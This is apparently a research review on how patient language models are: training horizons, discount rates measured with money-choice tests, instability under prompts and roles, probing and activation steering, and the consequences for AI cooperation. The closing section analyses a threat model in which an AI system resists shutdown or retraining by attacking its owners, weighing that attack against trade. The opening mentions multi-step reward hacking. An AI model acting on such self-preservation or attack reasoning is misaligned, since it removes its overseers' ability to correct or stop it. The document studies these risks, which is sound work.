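Commercial developers may find the condition about choosing between versions hard to meet. If a company trains several models on short episodes and keeps the one whose customers stay longest, it is running a slow outer loop that could favour models that give up something now for a later benefit. The effect is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' game, where it grew with the number of learners and how often they were replaced, because a company might choose between only a handful of models every few months.

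Most of these experiments also observed agents in the tasks they trained on, so they show whether a short horizon stops an agent from learning a particular long-term strategy, not whether the agent cares about the future in general. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this point. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step cheating, but they note that a model whose developers gave it a "character" might cheat for reasons that didn't come from its reinforcement learning.

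Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a language model on the same tasks, one with a short horizon and one with a long horizon. They would then give both copies an unfamiliar task in which they could accept a lower score in exchange for a benefit after the episode ends. If only the long-horizon copy accepted the lower score, its training horizon would have carried over to a new situation. If both copies accepted it equally often, their patience would probably have come from somewhere else, such as the text they learned from before reinforcement learning.

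## How steeply language models discount money

Most measurements of language models' patience come from choices between sums of money, and the results seem to conflict, partly because of the tests themselves. Models from 2023 looked much less patient than people. Newer models look more patient than people in one test, and in another they discount at roughly the interest rate a bank might charge.

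### From answers to a rate

Researchers usually measure discounting with a choice list, a series of choices between a sooner payment and a later one in which one amount changes slightly each time. The amount at which a model switches to the later payment gives its implied annual interest rate.

Researchers who assume hyperbolic discounting calculate k instead. Someone who finds $50 now and $100 in 200 days equally good has a k of 0.005 per day, because 100/(1 + 0.005 × 200) = 50. The annual interest rate implied by a given k falls as the wait gets longer. With a k of 0.005 per day, a person wants a return of about 450% a year to wait 30 days, but 59% a year to wait five years.

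Psychologists often measure k with Kris Kirby's 27-item questionnaire, which covers sums of up to $85 and delays of one week to about six months. One question offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and another offers $11 today or $30 in a week. Waiting for the $55 is the better choice only if k is below 0.00016, while waiting for the $30 is better if k is below about 0.25. A person's score is the k consistent with the largest number of their answers.

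A list of questions can measure only the discount rates its questions cover. The smallest premium in the eight questions that Mazyaki and colleagues used is one cent on 19 cents for a three-week wait, which amounts to about 140% a year. Their list therefore can't distinguish a model that discounts at 1% a year from one that discounts at 100%.

### Early models looked less patient than people

Goli and Singh tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. They told each model to assume it was a survey participant and asked it to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The gap between the two dates ranged from 1 to 36 months, and the interest from 5% to 200% a year. With a one-year gap, the later reward ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. They asked every question in 22 languages and swapped the order of the options half the time.

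GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest made almost no difference, so no discount rate can describe its choices. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are the same. The label describes GPT-3.5's neglect of the amounts but not all of its choices, since a strictly lexicographic model would never choose the later reward. GPT-3.5 was also poor at comparing amounts, choosing the larger reward only 74% of the time when both came on the same date.

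GPT-4 waited more often when the interest was higher, so Goli and Singh could estimate its discount rate. Their model includes a noise parameter because GPT-4 sometimes picked the option with the lower present value. With dollars and English prompts, the estimated rate was 119% a year, which makes $1,000 now worth as much as $2,190 in a year. Earlier studies that asked people similar questions in dollars found rates between 4% and 30%. With Danish kroner and Danish prompts, GPT-4's rate was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% in two studies of Danes.

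GPT-4's discount rate also depended on the language of the offer. Speakers of German, Mandarin and some other languages can talk about tomorrow in the present tense, and economists have found that they tend to save more. When Goli and Singh offered tokens to GPT-4, they estimated its rate at between 172% and 195% in ten such languages and between 195% and 221% in twelve others. GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from its training text. Individual languages differed much more, though. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. Some of this difference could come from the translations, which another copy of GPT produced. But if the translations were accurate, GPT-4 discounted the same offers at different rates, which is hard to reconcile with a single settled time preference.

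When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing, its discount rates fell to between 121% and 147%. GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often in its explanations as the gap between the dates grew. If these explanations reflect how it chose, the rates include an allowance for risk as well as any pure time preference.

*LLM economicus?* used much longer delays. Nine models chose between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Each model faced all 217 combinations of amount and delay 100 times. Six models failed a basic test of competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, for instance, sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later.

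For each of the three models that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro), the team found the switching point, the immediate sum at which the model was equally likely to take the money or wait for $1,000. A switching point of $400 for a five-year delay would give a k of (1,000/400 − 1)/5, or 0.3 per year. All three models discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment that the team based its design on. The hyperbolic curve explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points but only 57% in Gemini's, so Gemini's k is a rough summary at best.

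Both teams tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, and both found it less patient than the people they compared it with. They worded their prompts differently, offered different delays and used different comparison groups, which makes the result fairly convincing for that version.

### Later models and ordinary interest rates

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025, using the prompt that asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The delays were one month, six months, one year and five years. The implied discount rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 models were at 7.5% or below. Many real loans and investments have rates in this range, so the models may have been applying market rates.

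To find a model's rate, the team plotted how often it accepted each later sum. The graph for a perfectly consistent model would be a step, because the model would refuse every sum below a certain amount and accept every sum above it. The team chose the rate whose step was closest to the model's actual choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between that step and those choices. For example, if a model refuses every sum up to $105 in a year, accepts $106 half the time and always accepts $107 or more, its rate is about 5.8% and its reliability is 0.97. A model that chose at random would score 0.5.

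Reliability ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5. The 15 models tested on arithmetic chose correctly at least 94% of the time when told which interest rate to apply. Random answers and poor calculation therefore can't explain most of the differences between models.

A single rate still hides some variation between delays. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays |
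|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

Fourteen of the 16 models had a higher rate at one month than at six. Fish and colleagues note that *Utility Engineering* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) suggests language models discount hyperbolically, which would produce this fall. But a hyperbolic discounter's rate should keep falling as the delay grows, and 12 of the 16 models had a higher rate at five years than at one. A hyperbola therefore describes most of these models poorly, although some of the increases are tiny and several models answered the five-year questions less consistently.

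Fish and colleagues suggest that models may add a fixed amount for any wait, to cover inconveniences such as keeping track of a payment. Even a small fixed amount raises the annual rate a lot when the delay is short. GPT-4o's annual rate is 12.7% for a one-month delay and 5.7% for a one-year delay, a difference equivalent to requiring an extra 59 cents for the month's wait.

This explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview fairly well. Its rates imply that it switched to the later payment at about $102.09 after one month, $106.40 after six months and $112.75 after a year. An 11% interest rate plus a fixed cost of $1.17 would give $102.09, $106.82 and $112.80 for the same periods. A hyperbola that matches the one-month figure would give about $112.50 after six months and $125 after a year, which is much too high. Neither formula works for five years, where the model switched at about $157 and the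 fixed-cost formula gives about $174. The model also mentioned such a cost in one of 20 attempts, when it turned down $105 in a month. It wrote that the extra $5 wouldn't make up for the wait and the trouble of managing a future payment. It also cited the risk of not being paid and the usefulness of ready cash.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the user's name affected the rate by adding each of 36 names to the prompt for six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates, and the name explained about 0.3%, no more than chance would produce. They found a gender difference in one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose average rate was 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. At those rates, a woman would have to be offered about 80 cents more per $100 than a man before the model advised waiting a year. The team tested for differences by both gender and race in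 each of the six models. With twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive, so this result needs repeating.

### Models that look more patient than people

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the Kirby questionnaire to two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The 4-billion-parameter model had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day. The 8-billion-parameter model, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016. The comparison figure for people was 0.013, so people discounted five to eight times as steeply as these models.

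The exact match between three models probably means little, because the questionnaire is coarse. A model with a k of 0.0016 would take $54 today over $60 in 111 days, but would wait 89 days for $60 rather than take $49 today. So would a model with any k between 0.0010 and 0.0025. Asking the Qwen models to reason step by step made the smaller one less patient and the larger one more patient.

To compare these results with the earlier ones, we can convert them all into what $100 at a later date is worth today. In the table, we assume that each yearly rate applies at both delays.

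| Who chose | Measured rate | $100 in 30 days | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English and dollars | 119% a year | $93.80 | $46 |
| Danish adults in one study | 28% a year | $98.00 | $78 |
| People, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 | $71.90 | $17 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | k = 0.0025 | $93.00 | $52 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | k = 0.0016 | $95.40 | $63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% a year | $99.10 | $89 |
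| A 5% discounter, for comparison | 5% a year | $99.60 | $95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% a year | $99.70 | $96 |

GPT-4 and the smaller Qwen model value these payments almost equally, but Goli and Singh found GPT-4 much less patient than people, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the Qwen model much more patient. The findings differ because the studies used different human benchmarks. People in the Danish study valued $100 in a year at $78, whereas the Kirby figure, a k of 0.013, implies only $17. If Goli and Singh had used the Kirby figure, they would also have found GPT-4 more patient than people.

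The $17 should be read with some caution because it extends the curve to a year, while the Kirby questionnaire asks about delays of six months at most. The k of 0.013 also matches the average that Kirby and his colleagues reported in 1999 for a small group of people who didn't use drugs, whom they compared with heroin addicts. Other groups could have quite different averages. But the gap between the human benchmarks is just as clear at 30 days, which doesn't require extending the curve.

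### Models, prompts or instruments

The models' own rates, which don't depend on the choice of human benchmark, may differ so much because Fish and colleagues' questions couldn't detect high rates. They considered only values from 0% to 20% when calculating a model's overall rate, and the largest sums they offered were $105 after a month and $120 after a year. A person with a k of 0.013 would want $139 after a month and $575 after a year. Such a person would refuse every offer, so the test can't measure how impatient they are.

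But this limit didn't produce the low rates. If the 16 models had discounted as steeply as GPT-4 did in 2023, they would have taken the $100 every time, and their overall rates would have been at or near 20%. Instead they often chose to wait, and the highest overall rate was 11.4%.

The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that the form of the test matters. A model with a k of 0.0016 would choose $100 now over anything less than $129 after six months, $158 after a year or $392 after five years, so it would have refused every offer at these delays in Fish and colleagues' test. But all the Claude and Gemini models in that test switched to the later payment at $113 or less for a one-year delay. Conversely, a model that discounted at 5% a year would choose to wait in all 27 of Kirby's questions, because even the least generous offers a return of nearly 6% a year.

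No single discount rate could produce both sets of answers. The two teams may have tested different versions of Claude and Gemini, but none of the ten versions that Fish and colleagues tested came close to a k of 0.0016. A fixed cost of waiting is also not enough to explain the difference. At 5% a year, $54 grows to about $54.80 in 111 days, so a model would turn down $60 only if it valued the inconvenience of waiting at more than $5. Imitation is more plausible. Psychologists have published many results from Kirby's questionnaire over decades, so a model that recognises the questions may answer roughly as a fairly patient person would.

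Prompts may explain much of the gap between GPT-4 in 2023 and later models as well. Goli and Singh asked the model to choose as a survey participant would, and in their main test told it not to explain its choice. Fish and colleagues asked for advice with reasons, which gives a model more reason to consider interest rates. GPT-4's discount rates stayed above 120% even when it reasoned step by step, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. Measuring how much the models themselves have changed would require giving the old and new ones the same prompt.

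Calculating a discount rate may be a mistake for some models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models later payments of about $25, $55 or $85 and varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. A model that discounts should wait more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern. Qwen3-4B showed weak or irregular trends, although it may not have been the same version that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. A questionnaire produces a k for any set of answers, so the k of 0.0025 may describe that model's choices poorly. Fish and colleagues' rates are easier to trust because their reliability scores guard against this problem.

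Models can also resemble people in one kind of choice about time and not in another. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) describes two studies from the same year. In one, models valued travel time about as much as people do. In the other, models differed from each other in how they traded waiting time against money. These studies measure what an hour is worth rather than how much less a later payment is worth, so a model could match people on travel time and still discount money at a very different rate.

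### Whether more capable models are more patient

Fish and colleagues' test is the best place to look for an effect of capability, because all 16 models answered the same questions. The discount rate of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell from 11.4% (Claude 3.5) to 6.9% (Claude 4) and 6.8% (Claude 4.5), and that of its Opus models fell from 7.5% to 5.3%. OpenAI's rate fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.1% for GPT-4.1, then rose to 4.9% for GPT-5. Google's fell from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

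The increase at Google is large enough to change the advice users get. Gemini 2.5 Pro would recommend waiting a year for $110 over taking $100 now, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview would recommend taking the $100. Both models could do the calculation, scoring 1.00 when Fish and colleagues told them which interest rate to use.

Release dates are only a rough guide to capability, but Fish and colleagues also tested eight of the models on three business tasks: buying equipment on a budget, assigning workers to jobs and setting prices as demand changed. The table shows each model's average score, out of 100, on the hardest versions of these tasks.

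| Model | Average score | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 85.9 | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.9 | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 43.4 | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.2 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 6.7% |

The discount rates do not rise down the table, as they would if more capable models were more patient. The rank correlation between score and patience is about −0.14, where 1 would mean that a better score always went with a lower rate and 0 would mean no relationship. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they show no sign of a strong one.

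Gemini 3 Pro Preview also fits poorly with the argument that better forecasters discount less. It did best at setting prices, largely because it detected trends and cycles in demand and adjusted to them in advance, yet it had one of the two highest discount rates. The argument could still hold for other decisions. A model has little to forecast when it is offered a fixed sum on a fixed date, so its forecasting skill can have little effect on its answer.

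Fish and colleagues used the default settings, so the newer Claude models answered without extended reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview used a high level of it. Comparisons between developers therefore mix the effect of the model with the effect of its settings. Comparisons between the Claude 4, 4.1 and 4.5 models avoid this problem. The newer model in each of these lines had a lower discount rate, although the fall from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was only 0.1 percentage points.

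Consistency changed more clearly with release date than patience did. Release date explained about half of the variation in reliability scores across the 16 models, with newer models generally scoring higher. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's overall score of 0.84 was low for a new model, mainly because its discount rate was much higher at one month than at longer delays. It scored at least 0.89 at each individual delay.

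## Whether the choices of language models hold steady and can be changed

Each discount rate in the previous section comes from one set of questions. If a model has a settled time preference, swapping the order of the options shouldn't change its choices, while a longer delay or a deadline should change them in a predictable direction. Researchers have tested both predictions. They have also tried to shift models' choices towards the present or the future, either by instructing the models or by altering their internal activity.

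An answer that changes with the order of the options is weak evidence of how a model values time. If the answer changes because someone asked the model to favour the present, the model may simply be following instructions.

### Repeated questions and reordered options

Some models gave different answers when Mazyaki and colleagues repeated their eight questions about waiting for 20 cents. DeepSeek's model once turned down a 33% return for waiting three more weeks but accepted 43%. Another time, it turned down 18% but accepted 25%. The point at which a Qwen3 model switched its choice also moved, from question 5 to question 4.

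Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal, but the amount differed greatly among the 12 models in the study. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the two models to random number generators. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time, even when the prompt told them to favour the present or the future. This could reflect a firm preference or a stock reply to this kind of list. Fish and colleagues' larger test gives a better picture of recent models, which mostly answered consistently and gave nearly the same rate whatever the user's name was.

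Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order of the options and changed their labels. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, the model mostly made the same choice after these changes. However, they selected this model partly because its answers were stable, and they report that the choices of other models of similar size shifted under the same changes.

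### Longer delays and larger premiums

Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* didn't respond to delays and premiums as a model that discounts should. The researchers found this by fitting a formula to each model's choices between offers such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days:

probability of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. In a model that discounts, b₁ is negative, because a longer delay makes waiting less attractive, and b₂ is positive. Suppose b₀ is −1, b₁ is −0.005 per day and b₂ is 5. The model is then equally likely to take either option when the premium is 23% for 30 days or 38% for 180 days. If b₁ were +0.005 instead, those premiums would be 17% and 2%.

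Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer waits, even though it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B came closest to the expected pattern. It required higher premiums for longer delays but discounted only weakly over short ones. The study tested small open models, so its results may not apply to the most capable systems.

The study also tested general rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models that reasoned before answering followed these rules more often than models that didn't, but reasoning didn't reliably produce sensible choices about delay.

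In one answer, Qwen3-8B went wrong on a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It worked out that at a realistic interest rate, $100 would grow to only about $100.05 by the next day, so the $105 was better. It then considered a rate of 5% a day, noted that the question didn't state a rate, and eventually answered "Indifferent". An agent that really discounted at 5% a day would value $1 million in a year at about 2 cents today. The model's reasoning suggests that it was unsure how to interpret the question rather than extremely impatient.

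### Deadlines that rule out one option

A deadline can determine a choice regardless of the agent's time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years, and told them to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is between one and five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the size of the larger sum doesn't matter.

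The team tested 30 models on 960 such prompts. With deadlines of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the payment that would arrive too late 47–53% of the time. Its answer depended heavily on the order of the options, so it wasn't guessing at random. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

Only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models used an all-or-nothing rule that failed at longer deadlines. For instance, a model that took the early payment whenever there was a deadline would get a perfect score for deadlines of one to five years, but would be wrong at 20 years, when the larger payment also arrives in time.

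Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 therefore gave steady answers without a deadline but couldn't adjust them to one. Consistent answers to a single kind of question are weak evidence that a model is weighing time. The frontier models' results are better evidence of competence, but they don't show how patient those models are, since both patient and impatient agents should take the $20,000.

### Reasoning before answering

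In tests by Goli and Singh and by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, asking models to reason first made GPT-4 and the larger Qwen3 model more patient but the smaller Qwen3 model less patient. These opposite shifts give some reason to doubt that reasoning simply corrects careless answers and reveals a model's underlying preference.

The larger Qwen model was already the more patient of the two, so reasoning widened the gap between them. This is hard to explain if reasoning helps models work out one correct answer, such as a market interest rate. Reasoning may instead lead each model to interpret the question differently. A discount rate measured with reasoning switched off may not apply when the same model reasons, as many agents do before they act.

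### Instructions and roles

Mazyaki and colleagues also tried to change models' choices by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented in all its answers. They then compared the average discount factors under the two instructions. Someone who finds 16 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks equally good has a discount factor of 0.8 over the three weeks. The factors in this test could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference between the two instructions was 0.33.

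Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that difference. GPT-4o discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented, though its answers varied so much that this may be chance. The abstract mentions a comparison with human decision-makers, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part or what they chose, so we can't tell whether people would have responded more or less strongly than the models to the same instructions.

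The two models that responded strongly both reason before answering, while DeepSeek-chat and Grok-3, from the same two companies, don't. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so a model without separate reasoning had no room to work out what being future-oriented meant for eight offers. The difference may therefore reflect how well the models could apply a vague instruction rather than how firmly they held a preference.

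The team also assigned the models roles. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini were more willing to wait when told to act as a finance minister, and took earlier payments when told they were living through a national disaster. Telling models they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect. The disaster prompt changed the value of the payments as well as the role, because a person short of necessities has more use for money now and more reason to doubt a later payment. It would then make sense to take the earlier payment even with no pure time preference.

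The same two models also chose patiently when told to act as an AI assistant. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models that understand time orientation come to regard themselves as future-oriented. But the prompt assigned the "AI assistant" role too, and people often describe AI systems as careful planners, so the models may have been imitating that description.

The reasoning that models write out sometimes shows that they are playing a role. In *Sparks of Rationality*, researchers told Qwen3-8B to pretend to be a frightened person and asked it again to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It noted that the user wanted it to express fear, considered what a frightened person might do, and took the $100. In a separate test of risk, Qwen3-4B refused almost every gamble when told to act afraid, which is much more extreme than how people respond. Models may exaggerate an impatient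 role in the same way, so their answers in a role could be a poor guide both to how impatient people behave and to how the models behave without a role.

### Looking for time preference inside a model

Researchers can also study what happens inside a model as it chooses. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, and these numbers determine what it writes next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices between sooner and later options.

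One of their methods was probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can read a distinction from the model's internal numbers at a given layer. They used pairs of answers that differed in outlook but contained no explicit words about time. One pair was "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The classifier told short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they shuffled the labels, so the classifier wasn't just fitting noise. However, accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the distinction may have come from word choice.

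Probing shows that information is present in the model but not whether the model uses it, so the team tested for use with activation patching. They ran the model on two similar prompts that led to different preferences, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much the choice changed. The components with the largest effects were in layers 21, 24, 31 and 35. Both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, so the results mainly concern how the model responds to deadlines, which it handles badly.

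Four methods linked time preference to layers 17 to 35. The team calls time preference "localizable", but these layers make up more than half of the model, though a few components within them stand out. The same layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, which has nothing to do with time. It would therefore be wrong to think that a single part of the model stores its discount rate.

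The team also found that while the model reads the prompt, its internal activity distinguishes periods ranging from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, that activity falls into just two groups, one for each choice. So the model represents time in some detail, but little of that detail seems to reach its answer.

### How steering works

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity as it writes, without retraining it or changing the prompt. To steer a model towards long-term choices, researchers record its activity on pairs of short-term and long-term answers. They then find a direction that separates the two groups and add a multiple of it to the activity at a chosen layer. Subtracting the direction instead steers the model towards short-term answers.

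A real model uses thousands of numbers at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activity is (3, 1) for long-term answers and (1, 1) for short-term ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. If the model's activity on a new question is (2, 5), steering with a strength of 4 adds (4, 0), which gives (6, 5). The remaining layers then process (6, 5) as usual.

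Rios-Sialer and colleagues took a steering direction from a probe and tested it on 20 new choices. Steering at layer 22 with strength 50 raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, from roughly 1.2:1 to 4:1. In open-ended writing, the model wrote more about immediate problems when steered towards the short term and more about strategy when steered towards the long term. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate, which is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of where the model makes its choice.

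At a strength of 60 in either direction, the model's writing got worse, so the strongest useful setting was close to one that degraded the writing. *Sparks of Rationality* steered Qwen3-8B strongly towards fear, and the model wrote that it was shaking, repeatedly lost track of the question about $105 tomorrow, and then took the $100. An impatient choice produced this way could result from confusion as much as from a change in how the model values time.

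### From verbal choices to money

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested whether a direction learned from one kind of answer also affects other kinds. They used Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers, with its reasoning switched off, and learned the direction from 400 questions that did not involve choosing between payments. One question asked what to consider when planning a project, and contrasted what the team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years.

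They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another later. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later payment was between 1 and 100 times as large as the immediate one. For each delay, they estimated how high this multiple had to be before the model would recommend waiting. The table shows the average estimate across all delays, alongside results for new verbal choices. The verbal results come from steering at layer 44 and the money results from steering at layer 40.

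| Steering | Long-term option chosen, verbal questions | Later payment chosen, money questions | Average multiple required to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | 33.7% | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 76.8% | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Strongly towards the long term | 93.1% | 80.4% | 1.12 |

The multiples are approximate because the offers were widely spaced in size. A model that refused to wait for twice the immediate sum but waited for five times would get a multiple of about 3.2, no matter where between the two it would switch. This imprecision is much too small to explain the gap between the two directions of steering, especially at long delays. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always took the immediate payment, even when the later one was 100 times larger, which implies a discount rate above 58% a year. When steered towards the long term, it waited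 for less than 1.8 times as much, which implies a rate of about 6% a year.

To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect, Mráz and Shenk also steered with random directions. These moved the multiple too, but not consistently towards patience or impatience. Across the layers they tested, reversing the learned direction raised the required multiple by a factor of 4.6 to 14.5, while reversing a random direction changed it by a factor of 0.39 to 1.69. The learned direction therefore affects choices about money and delay in particular.

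Steering may change something broader than time preference. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more practical and urgent. In one training example about a system failure, the long-term answer was to redesign the system and the short-term answer was to contain the damage. Steering might therefore make the model write like a cautious strategist, who would often recommend waiting. This explanation is more plausible because the money question asked the model to advise a user. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that they may have steered a general style of answer, and they didn't compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

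The strongest steering was a large disturbance, more than a third the size of the model's normal activity at the steered layers. The experiment shows that a developer could change the advice a model gives about saving, but not that a small change in ordinary use would have a similar effect.

A model that can be steered may still have a settled time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite evidence that brain interventions can change people's choices between sooner and later rewards, but we don't conclude that people have no preferences. Unexplained changes in a model's answers to a repeated question are better evidence against a settled preference, because nobody has intervened on the model or changed the offer.

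### From questionnaires to long tasks

These results would matter more for AI agents if a model's answers predicted its behavior during long tasks. Among these studies, Mráz and Shenk's experiment with TravelPlanner comes closest to testing this. In this benchmark, a model plans a multi-day trip, including transport, meals, hotels and sights. They steered the model on 180 requests and counted how many commonsense checks its plans passed.

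Moderate steering towards the long term improved the plans, and steering towards the short term made them worse. Very strong steering towards the long term also made them worse, probably because it disrupted the model's writing. So the direction learned from verbal choices affected a practical task as well as stated preferences. Mráz and Shenk treat this as weaker evidence than the money results, since they don't know which checks the steered plans passed or failed.

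Planning a good itinerary is also evidence of ability more than patience. The model has to keep many details consistent over several days, but it gives up nothing now to get something later. Even a perfectly impatient agent would have the same reason to get the details right if it wanted to hand over a good plan immediately.

The other three studies measured answers to separate questions. None of the four required an agent to save resources over many steps and deal with the consequences, so they don't show that a model with a low discount rate on a questionnaire would act patiently as an agent. The deadline results give a reason to doubt it, because an agent on a long project has to notice which payoffs will arrive in time. Many of the models couldn't do this reliably even when a single prompt contained all the information they needed.

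Steering could help test whether an agent's verbal choices are connected to its actions. Suppose an agent has a research budget that grows by 5% in each round in which it spends nothing, and its goal is to run as many experiments as possible within 20 rounds. Researchers could steer it with a direction learned from verbal choices and see whether it spent its budget earlier or later. They would first need to check that the steered agent still understood the growth rate and the deadline. If steering changed the agent's answers about money but not when it spent the budget, questionnaires would be a poor guide to its behavior. If both changed together across different tasks and moderate steering strengths, that would strengthen the case that the same internal process influenced both.

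## What an AI's patience does to cooperation, bargaining and shutdown

If a future AI agent has a steady discount rate and acts on it, patience gives it more to lose when a profitable relationship ends, which may make a patient agent seem a safer partner. But patience also makes lasting control more valuable to the agent, strengthens its bargaining position, and increases what it would give up to keep itself running.

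### A choice between trade and attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that partly conflict with ours. The owners of such a system would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would want to stop them. The article models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if they ignored each other.

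A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. Each exchange earns each side 3. That is far less than 5,000, but the two sides can trade again in the next round, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade.

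This calculation counts every round equally. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever has a present value of 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would in general just increase the number of rounds needed, but that is true only of very patient agents.

| Discount factor per round | Present value of trading forever | Rounds until trade beats attack |
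|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |

How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade every day, a discount factor of 0.9994 corresponds to a discount rate of about 24% a year, and most investors would be patient enough to meet that limit. The limit falls to 3.2% a year if they trade weekly and 0.06% if they trade yearly. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested had rates between 4% and 11%, so they would be patient enough if they traded daily but not weekly, assuming they acted in line with their advice about money.

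The limits differ because they depend on how much a year of trade is worth compared with a successful attack. Daily trade brings 1,095 a year, or 22% of what an attack brings, while a single trade a year brings 3. Salib and Goldstein describe their payoffs as schematic, so the 24% isn't a forecast. But any finite gain from trade and any immediate prize for attacking would produce a limit of this kind.

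### Replacement and mistrust

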